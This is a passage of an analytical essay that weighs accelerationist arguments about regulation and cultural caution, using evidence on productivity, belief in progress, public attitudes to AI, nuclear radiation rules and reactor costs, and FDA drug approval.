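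An accelerationist can reasonably reply that growth need not slow when ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. But they can't keep doing so forever if populations shrink, as Andreessen says is already happening in developed countries, and machines that do research would then become extremely valuable. The finding therefore weakens the claim that regulation explains the slowdown and strengthens the claim that delaying useful AI would sacrifice a lot of growth, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous that AI would be.

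Productivity statistics alone can't establish whether caution slows growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour outside farming grew by about 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007, 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019 and 1.8 per cent from late 2019 to late 2024. The number of federal rules grew in both the fast and the slow years. Recessions, investment and the spread of new software also affect productivity, sometimes years later. Strong growth under existing rules wouldn't show how fast the economy would have grown without them, and a productivity boom after deregulation wouldn't prove Andreessen right unless someone could separate the effect of deregulation from everything else that changed.

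### What a cost figure leaves out

Even if the $4 trillion figure were exactly right, it would not show that the rules were a mistake. People want regulation for what it provides, so those benefits have to be weighed against the cost.

Gross domestic product is a particularly poor measure of the benefits of regulation. If a power station fits a filter and a thousand people avoid lung disease, the cost of the filter shows up in the industry's accounts, but the years of healthy life hardly show up in GDP, and the avoided hospital bills reduce it. Some benefits do reach the statistics, since healthy people work more, but often in a different industry from the one that paid, so a study that compares regulated industries with one another will tend to miss them.

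In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would cost about $65 billion in 2020 and bring benefits worth about $2 trillion, mostly by preventing early deaths from fine particles. The agency was evaluating its own program, and the total depends on the value it puts on a life. But the estimated benefits are about thirty times the costs, so they would still be about three times the costs if the agency had overstated them tenfold. The amendments also added many uses of the word "shall" to RegData's count.

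This does not mean that every rule is worth keeping. A few very good rules could offset hundreds of useless ones in the total, just as a high total cost could include a few rules that are worth far more than they cost. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that some rules encourage new business. Hygiene inspections, for example, may make diners more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant. The national figures are a reason to look for rules to remove, but they can't be used to identify which ones.

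### Three criticisms and the replies to them

Critics accuse Andreessen of using history selectively. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that greatly increased harvests from the 1960s, but doesn't mention that foundations and governments paid for much of the research. He uses the Soviet Union's destruction of the Aral Sea to show that stagnant societies ruin nature, but leaves out asbestos, which capitalist companies sold for decades. Defenders can reply that a manifesto is not a history book, and that living standards rose enormously even accounting for the disasters. This is a sound defence of technology but a weaker one of fewer restrictions, because laws ended some of those disasters.

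The complaint that Andreessen ignores distribution is only partly fair. He says that he wants "everyone rich", that falling prices help every buyer and that productivity raises wages. He also sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But he doesn't discuss who loses in the meantime. He claims 300 years of evidence that technology drives wages up, but the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages could therefore lag behind output for a worker's whole career. The best reply is that wages did eventually catch up, and that a richer country can afford to compensate the losers. Whether it will is a political question, and Andreessen rejects one form of compensation, a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals".

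Andreessen's firm invests in AI and cryptocurrency, and strict rules could make many of its stakes worth less. Some supporters of strict rules also stand to gain from them, including established companies whose smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Andreessen's defenders can reply that an argument is no worse because the person making it profits from it. That reply works for claims a reader can check, such as the 2 per cent figure, but it is weaker where the reader has to trust his judgement, for instance about whether the risks of a new AI system are small.

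Andreessen's use of Nordhaus makes the conflict of interest worse. He takes the tiny share of the benefits that innovators keep as evidence that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". But a product could earn its maker $2, give its customers $98 of benefit and do $150 of harm to everyone else that no court will make the company pay for. Society would be $50 worse off, and the investor would still profit. When investors receive a small part of the benefit and bear none of the harm, their enthusiasm shows that they expect a product to sell, and it may well sell even if it does more harm than good.

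## The claim that a cautious culture weakens invention

Caution could slow invention through culture as well as through rules. A gifted student who keeps hearing that technology ruins things may choose law over a technical field, and a count of federal regulations would miss that effect. Accelerationists think this happens on a large scale. They argue that constant talk of risk, much of it from universities and the press, lowers enthusiasm for technology, so fewer people and less money go into ambitious work and less gets invented. Each step in this argument could be false even if the others were true.

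### Two versions of the complaint

Andreessen makes the strong version of the claim in his manifesto. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He lists "the ivory tower" among his enemies and accuses its experts of playing God with other people's lives while facing none of the consequences. He wants to bring back "the romance of technology", citing the train, the skyscraper and the split atom as examples.

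In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview by Pethokoukis, Andreessen said that critics make founders feel evil for trying to build something new. But he also said that the wider public is mostly optimistic, and that the trouble lies with elites, who set policy and can get people fired. His example was SpaceX's Starship rocket, which he said officials were keeping on the launch pad because it might threaten a bird. Part of what Andreessen calls culture is therefore regulation, which holds back invention in a different way from discouragement. A missing permit delays a rocket however keen its engineers are, and SpaceX's engineers did not lack enthusiasm.

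Nadia Asparouhova makes a more measured version of the argument in The New Atlantis. She traces e/acc to low morale inside large technology companies after 2016, when politicians and journalists turned against an industry used to praise. Verdon said that engineers he knew had come to hate themselves, and that he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". But Asparouhova thinks the industry was partly to blame. She uses the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between definite optimists, who plan a better future and work on it, and indefinite optimists, who merely expect one. Google's parent company, for instance, promised Toronto a district full of sensors and touchscreens but never built it.

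In her account, the backlash ended with founders starting companies in nuclear energy, aerospace and biotechnology, fields that investors had avoided. If she is right, more ambitious start-ups followed several years of harsh criticism, the opposite of what one would expect from Andreessen's argument.

### Whether belief in progress came first

Andreessen includes the economic historian Joel Mokyr among his "patron saints", and Mokyr's work is the best scholarly support for the cultural claim. Mokyr (2018) argues that technology advances faster when people believe that nature is there for human use, that they can understand it, and that science and technology can improve life. His 2016 book *A Culture of Growth* argues that such beliefs spread among educated Europeans before the Industrial Revolution. Scholars earned a reputation by sharing their discoveries across borders, and literate British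 craftsmen turned some of the new knowledge into machines. In a passage quoted in The Roots of Progress' *The virtuousness of technology*, Mokyr adds that too much respect for or fear of nature makes people less willing to manipulate it, which is close to e/acc's own complaint.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Mokyr half of the 2025 prize in economics, according to its *Press release* (2025), for identifying what sustained growth through technology requires. In the work the prize recognises, Mokyr explains how growth began by comparing societies in which hardly anyone expected useful knowledge to improve life with societies in which many people did. It takes a much larger inference to conclude that a rich country that already spends heavily on research will invent less because its writers have become more anxious.

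Mokyr relied mainly on what leading thinkers wrote, which left open whether ordinary readers met the same ideas. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, looked for an answer in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. Their 2024 draft, which used 173,031 works, explains the method. A program grouped words that tended to appear in the same books into 60 topics, which the researchers used to measure how far each book used the language of science, religion or political economy. They then gave each book a progress score, the percentage of its words that were "progress", "advance", "improvement", "rise", "stride", "amelioration" or "betterment".

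They also scored each book for industrial language, using terms from the indexes of a Victorian machinery handbook. During the eighteenth century, books that mixed the language of science with that of political economy became more progress-minded, especially if they also used industrial terms, while books written in purely scientific language did not. This fits Mokyr's view that what mattered was practical knowledge for people who made things.

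The score is crude because the program ignores the order and context of words. Two of the researchers' examples are books from 1735 that scored high on both progress and industry, one on the motion of fluids and the other on the barometer. Both may owe some of their score to the literal use of "rise", for water in a pump or mercury in a barometer. The researchers got similar results with another list, taken from a dictionary of 1708, that leaves out "rise", so literal uses of the word probably don't explain the whole pattern. The early evidence is also thin. In *Macroscope of English print culture*, Peter Grajzl and Peter Murrell describe the collection as very limited before 1700.

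Whether belief in progress came before industrialisation depends mostly on the dates. According to the draft's abstract, industrial books became more progress-minded from the seventeenth century, well before the factories. In the published version, which covers 50% more books, the change begins in the eighteenth century, when industrialisation was also starting. That leaves much less time for the belief to have come first.

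Even if writing about improvement clearly came before the rise in national income, that would not show which caused the other. People may have written about improvement because they could already see it, long before it was large enough to appear in national income. The historian Paul Slack found that until the late seventeenth century English writers used "improvement" mainly for farming, where better methods were already raising yields. Almelhem and colleagues say that their regressions do not show causation and that the influence could run the other way. Most likely it ran both ways, with visible successes making people more hopeful and that hope leading them to attempt more.

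### The rise of "risk" since the 1960s

The accelerationist claim is about the present, and in January 2024 the journalist John Burn-Murdoch extended the word-counting to recent books in the *Financial Times*. The economist Lynne Kiesling, a former student of Mokyr's, describes his analysis in Knowledge Problem's *Ideas, Progress, and Economic Growth*. Burn-Murdoch used Google's Ngram tool, which shows how often a word appears in millions of scanned books. In English and Spanish books since 1600, talk of progress rose before national income did, and both rose earlier in Britain than in Spain. Since the 1960s, words about progress and the future have become about 25 per cent less common in Western books and words about threats and worries several times more common, while growth has slowed.

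The Google Books collection is a poor sample of what people read. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) compare it to a library with one copy of each book, where a bestseller counts no more than a book nobody read. Scientific texts also make up a growing share of the collection, and medical researchers often write "risk". A change in the mix of books can produce a trend by itself. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) describes a published finding that societies had grown more depressed since 2000, which the historian Benjamin Schmidt attributed to a change in the kinds of books Google added.

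The word "risk" really has become more common. In *A brief history of risk*, Li, Hills and Hertwig (2020) found that its frequency in Google's books had increased about fourfold since the 1950s. They found a similar rise in a smaller American collection that keeps a steady balance of fiction and other genres from decade to decade. The words used around "risk" have also become more negative. However, the words "danger" and "fear" have been declining in use for two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the culture has simply become more frightened.

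The change is largely in what people mean by "risk". In the American collection, the word's closest neighbours in 1820 included "loss", "expense" and "danger". By 2000 they were "disease", "diabetes", "cancer", "rate" and "factors". A doctor who writes about risk factors for heart disease is using science to lengthen lives, but her use of the word would add to the apparent evidence of decline in an Ngram chart. Discussion of risk also follows events to some extent. AIDS appeared as a topic within two years of the first American diagnosis in 1981, peaked around 1995, when deaths did, and faded after 2000, once better treatments had arrived.

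The timing of economic growth is also hard to reconcile with the theory. A reader of The Roots of Progress, a pro-technology newsletter, objected that the world wars had already shattered faith in progress, yet the years from 1947 to 1973 saw some of the fastest growth in Western history. A defender could answer that the engineers of those years had grown up with the older optimism. That may be true, but if culture can take a generation or more to affect growth, the theory could fit almost any pattern of growth.

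### Fear of failure and fear of harm

The number of researchers rose enormously over the decades when talk grew gloomier, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips show. If that talk had kept people out of ambitious work, the number should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than the economy needed. Accelerationists can still argue that these researchers are working on timid projects, and there is some good evidence for this.

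In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested the effect of patient funding on American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for defined projects over a few years and was unlikely to renew a grant if the project had failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funded individual scientists, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review after five years. The economists compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won similar prizes early in their careers. After appointment, HHMI's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent as the comparison group would suggest. They also moved into newer subjects and published more papers that flopped, as would be expected if they were taking more risks.

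HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have spotted promise that was not reflected in early prizes, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, other researchers have found a similar reluctance among reviewers of research proposals. In an experiment at an American medical school, published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers each score 15 proposals. The reviewers gave lower marks to proposals that combined subjects in ways the medical literature had not. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that unusually novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in the long run but did worse in the first few years. A committee that looks at recent citations would therefore tend to pass over scientists whose novel work will later be highly cited.

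Academic caution probably does prevent some discoveries. But this is caution about wasting money, whereas Andreessen complains of caution about harming people. HHMI's biologists had more freedom to fail, but they worked in the same universities as the scientists they were compared with, and under broadly the same rules for handling dangerous microbes and protecting patients. The obvious lesson is to give good scientists longer grants with fewer conditions, which would require no change to any safety rule. Azoulay and his colleagues did not test the kind of academic caution that restricts research directly, such as ethics limits on vaccine trials.

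### What enthusiasm costs

Confidence in technology also leads people to put money into bad projects. Almelhem and colleagues found that many of the most progress-minded industrial books were about railways. One was an 1831 report by the engineer George Stephenson, who promised that a line between Limerick and Waterford would bring Ireland prosperity and a better standing among nations. The first trains on the route ran seventeen years later. In the mid-1840s British investors bid railway shares up far too high, and by 1850 the shares had lost more than half their value. The country still got a railway network, so some of the enthusiasm benefited society even as it ruined investors. But Stephenson was promoting a particular scheme, and a word count cannot separate a culture's belief in progress from the claims of people selling railways.

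Faith in progress has caused worse harm than financial losses. In a lecture in Lyon, Mokyr (2023) said that the belief "can and did badly misfire" and gave the example of eugenics, the attempt to breed better humans. Some of the best-educated progressives of the early twentieth century supported it. Thirty-two American states passed sterilisation laws, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people by force. It would have been better if universities had talked more about the risks.

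Visible safeguards can also create enthusiasm. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis stood on a hoist above a crowd in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, and his safety brake kept the hoist from falling. Passenger lifts, and later the skyscrapers that Andreessen admires, depended on people trusting that a broken cable would not kill them. Otis began by showing people the failure they feared. Critics who insist on safeguards may therefore do more for a technology's adoption than admirers who dismiss people's worries.

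### Where distrust of AI comes from

Most Americans in 2026 are wary of AI, which does not fit Andreessen's distinction between gloomy elites and a cheerful public. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Andreessen, however, was speaking in 2023 about technology in general, and people can happily use their phones while distrusting AI.

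Public worry about AI could come from warnings or from people's own experience, and survey averages cannot show which. One poll result points to warnings. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which nobody has learned from personal experience. They may have heard it from academics, films or the heads of AI companies. An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reported in 2025, gives firmer evidence. It found that headlines about AI and extinction made readers in Britain and the United States more worried about catastrophe, though they remained more worried about immediate harms.

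In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. The best-known warnings about AI are available everywhere, so they can't easily explain the difference by themselves. People in countries where living standards have risen quickly may have better reason to expect good things from a new technology. Newspapers may also cover AI differently between countries, which would make the media partly responsible for the difference.

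Even if academics did frighten the public, it would matter whether they were right. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". Temperament is not evidence about the technology, so either side may still be right, though an accelerationist might take Hinton's remark as an admission.

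Worry has not kept money or talent out of AI. People who feared what AI might do founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and investment rose sharply in the years when the warnings were loudest. Fisher and Severini suggest that this is partly because anyone who believes AI will transform society has a strong motive to build it before a rival does, and because investors can take a warning that AI could overpower humanity as a sign of how powerful it might be.

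## Nuclear power and the cost of radiation rules

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' leading example of a good technology that fear held back. In the 1950s many people expected reactors to become the main source of electricity. Two generations later they supplied only about 10 per cent of the world's electricity, as Crawford (2021) notes in a summary of *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, a book by Jack Devanney, an engineer who also works on reactor designs. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half. The economist Cochrane (2021) blames regulation alone, writing that it "killed this industry."

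Regulators limit the small amounts of radiation that a plant gives off in normal operation. They also require strong buildings, backup equipment and many checks to prevent a meltdown. Devanney and his readers are angriest about the rules on small doses, but the rules on accidents probably cost much more.

### How regulators estimate the harm from small doses

Large doses of radiation cause cancer, as studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed. For small doses, regulators rely on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

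extra risk = k × dose

Americans measure radiation doses in rem or millirem (thousandths of a rem). A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, and the average American receives about 620 a year from natural and artificial sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, calculates that an extra 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 to 20.35 per cent (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Over 70 years that adds up to 7 rem, so k, the added risk per rem, is about 0.05 percentage points.

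This figure is very hard to check at low doses because cancer is so common. To detect the extra deaths from a single rem, researchers would have to compare about ten million people who had received it with ten million similar people who had not. Nuclear workers, who wear dose meters for decades, provide better evidence. David Richardson and colleagues followed about 310,000 of them in France, Britain and the United States and reported in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose. The increase per rem was, if anything, larger at doses below about 10 rem.

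Critics of LNT reply that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received at once. The NRC accepts that repair complicates the relationship between dose and harm, but says no alternative model is ready for use. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. If the threshold were 1 rem, the limit for workers, 5 rem a year, would still be in the harmful range, but the doses that people living near plants normally receive would do no harm.

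### The rule that exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable"

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, lowering exposure has some benefit even when a plant already meets the legal limit. Regulators therefore require operators to stay below the limit and to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The American limits are 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers.

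Devanney argues that ALARA makes cheap nuclear power impossible. Suppose a reactor can produce electricity for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour while coal costs 5. A safety feature that adds 1 cent is affordable, so a regulator can call it reasonable. The same is true of each further feature until nuclear power costs as much as coal. If an engineer then finds a way to save a cent, the regulator can demand another cent's worth of protection. Devanney adds that regulators tighten the requirements but don't relax them. Coal became expensive in the 1970s and the cost of nuclear power rose with it, but when coal became cheaper after 1980, the nuclear requirements stayed.

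The written rule is more sensible than this. In its guidance, the NRC values avoiding one person-rem (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people) at about $5,200. On the LNT model, 2,000 person-rem cause one expected death, so the guidance implies spending up to about $10 million to prevent a death, in line with the figures other American agencies use. In 2021 the Commission rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that operators only had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose.

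But in July 2026 the NRC acknowledged that, in practice, operators' own spending benchmarks were generally well above its figure, and that the threat of enforcement encouraged them to reduce doses by rote. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". So Devanney is right that ALARA has led to waste, though some of it came from companies doing more than the guidance asked.

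His larger claim fits the evidence less well. If regulators raised the cost of nuclear power only until it matched coal, new American plants should cost about as much as their rivals, but they cost far more. The one-way ratchet could explain part of the gap. But South Korea kept building reactors cheaply, even though ALARA is an international principle. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, which also calls ALARA a ratchet, blames how large economies such as the United States, Britain and Germany have interpreted it. If so, the principle alone does not make reactors expensive, and other differences between countries must explain the cost.

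### Why American reactors became so expensive

In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke the cost of American nuclear plants into its parts and worked out how each had changed. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour, not from the standard reactor hardware. Unlike in most industries, later plants of a given design cost more than the first.

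The researchers looked most closely at the containment building, the thick shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they linked only about a third of the increase to safety requirements. Poor productivity on building sites mattered more. In recent plants, productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

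A third is probably too low an estimate of the effect of safety rules as a whole, because some soft costs come from regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC changed many requirements for plants that were already under construction. Crews had to wait for new drawings or tear out finished work, and the resulting cost would have looked like low productivity.

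Comparisons between countries seem to support the accelerationists more strongly. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. Costs rose steeply in the United States but more gently in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half over the decades, which shows that reactors do not have to become more expensive.

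Cochrane treats the contrast with South Korea as evidence against American regulators, but the two countries also organised construction differently. In South Korea, one state-owned company repeatedly built a few standard designs with experienced suppliers. In the United States, dozens of utilities hired different contractors to build plants that were often nearly unique. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effect of construction experience.

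In a 2017 reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler pointed out that nobody had independently checked the study's South Korean figures. They also criticised its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by assuming that a plant is built in one night. Alexander Gilbert and colleagues objected in the same journal that such figures hide the overruns and delays that worry investors.

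Interest makes slow construction much more expensive. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $6 billion, which the owner borrows in equal yearly instalments at 8 per cent. If construction takes five years, the debt at the end is about $7.0 billion. If it takes twelve, the debt is about $9.5 billion, even though the plant uses the same concrete and steel. Lovering and her co-authors defended overnight costs as the better way to compare countries with different interest rates. Overnight costs are better for showing what it takes to build a reactor, but a utility still has to pay the interest. A slow regulator can therefore add a lot to the cost of a plant without requiring any extra equipment.

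There is also some reason to doubt that South Korea got the same safety for less money. In 2012 and 2013, investigators there found that suppliers had faked safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. The fraud suggests that some oversight was weak, though it does not show that the plants were dangerous or that honest checks would have doubled their price.

Utilities had other reasons to cancel reactors. Before 1973 American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, fast enough to double every ten years. Growth then fell to between 2 and 3 per cent, and utilities found that they had ordered far more power stations than they needed. They cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Interest rates also rose sharply in the late 1970s, which hurt nuclear plants most because so much of their cost comes before they sell any electricity.

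The next wave of projects provides a better test of whether regulators were the obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion. Westinghouse, which designed them, had let construction begin before the detailed design was complete, and it went bankrupt in 2017. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two reactors of the same type after spending about $9 billion. Utilities never built the other ten, mainly because fracking had made natural gas cheap and demand for electricity had stopped growing. The NRC had approved all 14, but only after years of review, and the designs had to satisfy the rules that critics complain about.

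### The lives that nuclear power saved or could have saved

Burning coal releases fine particles that kill people through heart and lung disease, so every reactor that replaces a coal plant saves lives. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity reactors had produced by the deaths fossil fuels cause per unit of electricity, and assumed that coal would otherwise have generated nearly all of it.

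Kharecha and Hansen estimated the lives that existing reactors saved, but their method can also be used to estimate the lives lost because other reactors weren't built. They used about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and about 3 for gas. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so it prevents about 225 deaths a year if it replaces coal and about 22 if it replaces gas. A hundred such reactors, roughly the number American utilities cancelled, would have prevented about 22,500 deaths a year if they replaced coal or 2,200 if they replaced gas. The coal figure is the better guess for the 1980s, but it became less accurate as utilities fitted filters to coal plants and switched to gas. Where nobody needed the extra electricity, a new reactor might not have replaced anything.

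The highest estimates assume a much bigger nuclear industry. Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, calculated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million people had died because nuclear construction slowed down. He assumed that costs would have kept falling and construction would have kept accelerating at their early rates. Those rates are a poor guide, since manufacturers sold some early American plants at a loss to attract customers.

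Germany offers firmer evidence because its government closed reactors that already worked. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through those deaths, and concluded that only a large overestimate of the danger of an accident could justify them.

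Estimates of deaths from air pollution usually rest on an assumption much like LNT, that fine particles do some harm even at low concentrations. The evidence of harm is better for everyday levels of pollution than for radiation levels at the fence of a nuclear plant. Still, anyone who dismisses LNT as an unproven extrapolation should also ask how many of the estimated air-pollution deaths depend on a similar extrapolation.

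After the Fukushima accident, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and imported expensive fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions that had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. They found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died during cold spells. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. The estimate excludes the rest of the country and any deaths from dirtier air.

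These deaths resulted from keeping the reactors shut for years, rather than from checking them. Japan had just learned that its regulators had underestimated tsunamis, so restarting every coastal reactor the following month would have been reckless.

### What strict rules may have prevented

The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima. Officials in the prefecture attribute more than 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. Many of the dead were frail old people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes. Caution contributed to these deaths, since some evacuees would have been safer staying where they were. The government has estimated the cost of compensation and clean-up at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Chernobyl, in 1986, killed about 30 people within months, and United Nations agencies later projected up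 to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the most exposed people.

Even with both disasters included, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. But most of the world's reactors ran under strict rules, so this record can't show how safe they would be with fewer checks, just as a low number of aviation deaths is no argument for ending aircraft inspections. Chernobyl had no Western-style containment building. At Three Mile Island, where about half of the core melted, the containment held and very little radiation escaped.

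The expensive shell was therefore worth having. Rules that cut the last few millirem of routine exposure are harder to justify, because making a worker wear a respirator to avoid a trivial dose does nothing to prevent a meltdown. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, pointed out in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) that the respirator can even do harm by slowing the worker down and causing heat stress.

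### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with the aim of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He told it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider LNT and ALARA.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and replace it with what it calls a graded approach, in which operators must take more precautions as doses approach the limits. The limits would stay the same, though operators could apply for exceptions. According to Pappas, a plant that exposed the public to less than 25 millirem a year would not have to reduce the dose, and between 25 and 100 it could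 weigh the cost of a reduction against the benefit. The rule could take effect in early 2027, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.

For radioactive waste water, plants currently aim to expose the public to no more than 3 millirem a year. Someone who instead received 25 millirem a year for 70 years would receive about 1.5 rem more in total, which under the LNT model would raise their risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 1,300. The NRC expects actual doses to remain far lower. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, told Pappas he was not sure doses would stay that low without pressure from the regulator.

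Workers face a greater risk. Richardson, who led the study of nuclear workers, calculates that someone who received the full 5,000 millirem every year of a career could face an extra lifetime cancer risk of 20 per cent. Average doses are far below that level, partly because of ALARA. Higley suggested to McDermott that if the United States drops ALARA, it may need to adopt the lower international limit, which averages 2,000 millirem a year.

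Some critics agree that ALARA has problems but want to repair it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, told McDermott that ALARA already permits trade-offs between safety and cost. The American Nuclear Society's *Don’t scrap ALARA—modernize it* warns that courts could overturn licences if the NRC pays too little attention to how judges will examine its reasoning. Such a lawsuit could cause the delays that the reform is meant to end.

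The NRC estimates that its new radiation rule would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is trivial beside a plant that costs $30 billion. New designs might save more, for instance by using less shielding, and the estimate leaves out benefits that the agency could not quantify. But the saving would have to be hundreds of times larger to affect decisions about building reactors. A commenter on Devanney's newsletter calls ALARA "a symptom not a cause" and predicts that abolishing it will not change regulators' incentives.

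Faster licensing could matter more, because interest builds up during delays. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes an October rule under which most hearings on disputed licences should take about a year, instead of the several years they often took before. Hearings will also start while the NRC's staff are still reviewing the design. Another October rule makes it easier for applicants to use test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the agency told its independent safety committee to concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions.

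This last change carries the most risk, because the committee's job is to catch what the staff miss. The other changes mostly save time without lowering the standard a reactor must meet. The NRC (2026) has also issued construction permits for three advanced reactors this year, one of them for the first high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. It will take years to learn whether these plants are cheap. If construction takes off, part of the reason will be that data centres have made electricity demand grow again.

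### How much of the lost capacity was due to caution

Caution clearly led Germany to close its reactors, and accounted for much of the time that Japan's stood idle after the first safety checks. Those decisions caused thousands of deaths.

A reasonable guess is that safety regulation of all kinds accounts for a third to a half of the rise in American reactor costs and for a smaller share of the cancelled reactors. Suppose the cost of a reactor rose from $2,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt of capacity. If safety rules caused a third of the increase, the reactor would have cost about $4,700 without them, more than twice the original price. If they caused half, it would have cost $4,000. Some cancelled projects would have gone ahead at that price, but many would not, because utilities had overestimated demand and were paying high interest rates. Some of the money spent on safety bought worthwhile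 protection. The rules on small doses, which accelerationists criticise most, probably account for very little of the lost capacity.

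## Drug approval and the Covid-19 vaccines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides when companies may sell a new drug. Accelerationists have long accused it of letting people die while it makes sure that drugs are safe and effective. A patient with an untreatable disease has no alternative while a drug awaits approval, whereas a utility that cancels a nuclear reactor can burn coal instead. The accusation against the FDA is easier to test than the one against nuclear regulators because drug companies run controlled trials.

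### Who complains about which mistake

FDA officials have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from blocking a safe one, because deaths caused by the lack of a drug are hard to see. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional investigation into the agency's failure to approve a drug, but had lost count of the hearings that criticised approvals.

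AIDS was an exception. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments, and the agency soon found ways to make them available earlier. AIDS patients were organised and knew which drugs they were waiting for. Companies with an application under review also know what each month of delay costs them, and they have lobbyists. The pressure towards caution is probably strongest where patients are unorganised, or where a company has dropped a drug before anyone outside the company heard of it.

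### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

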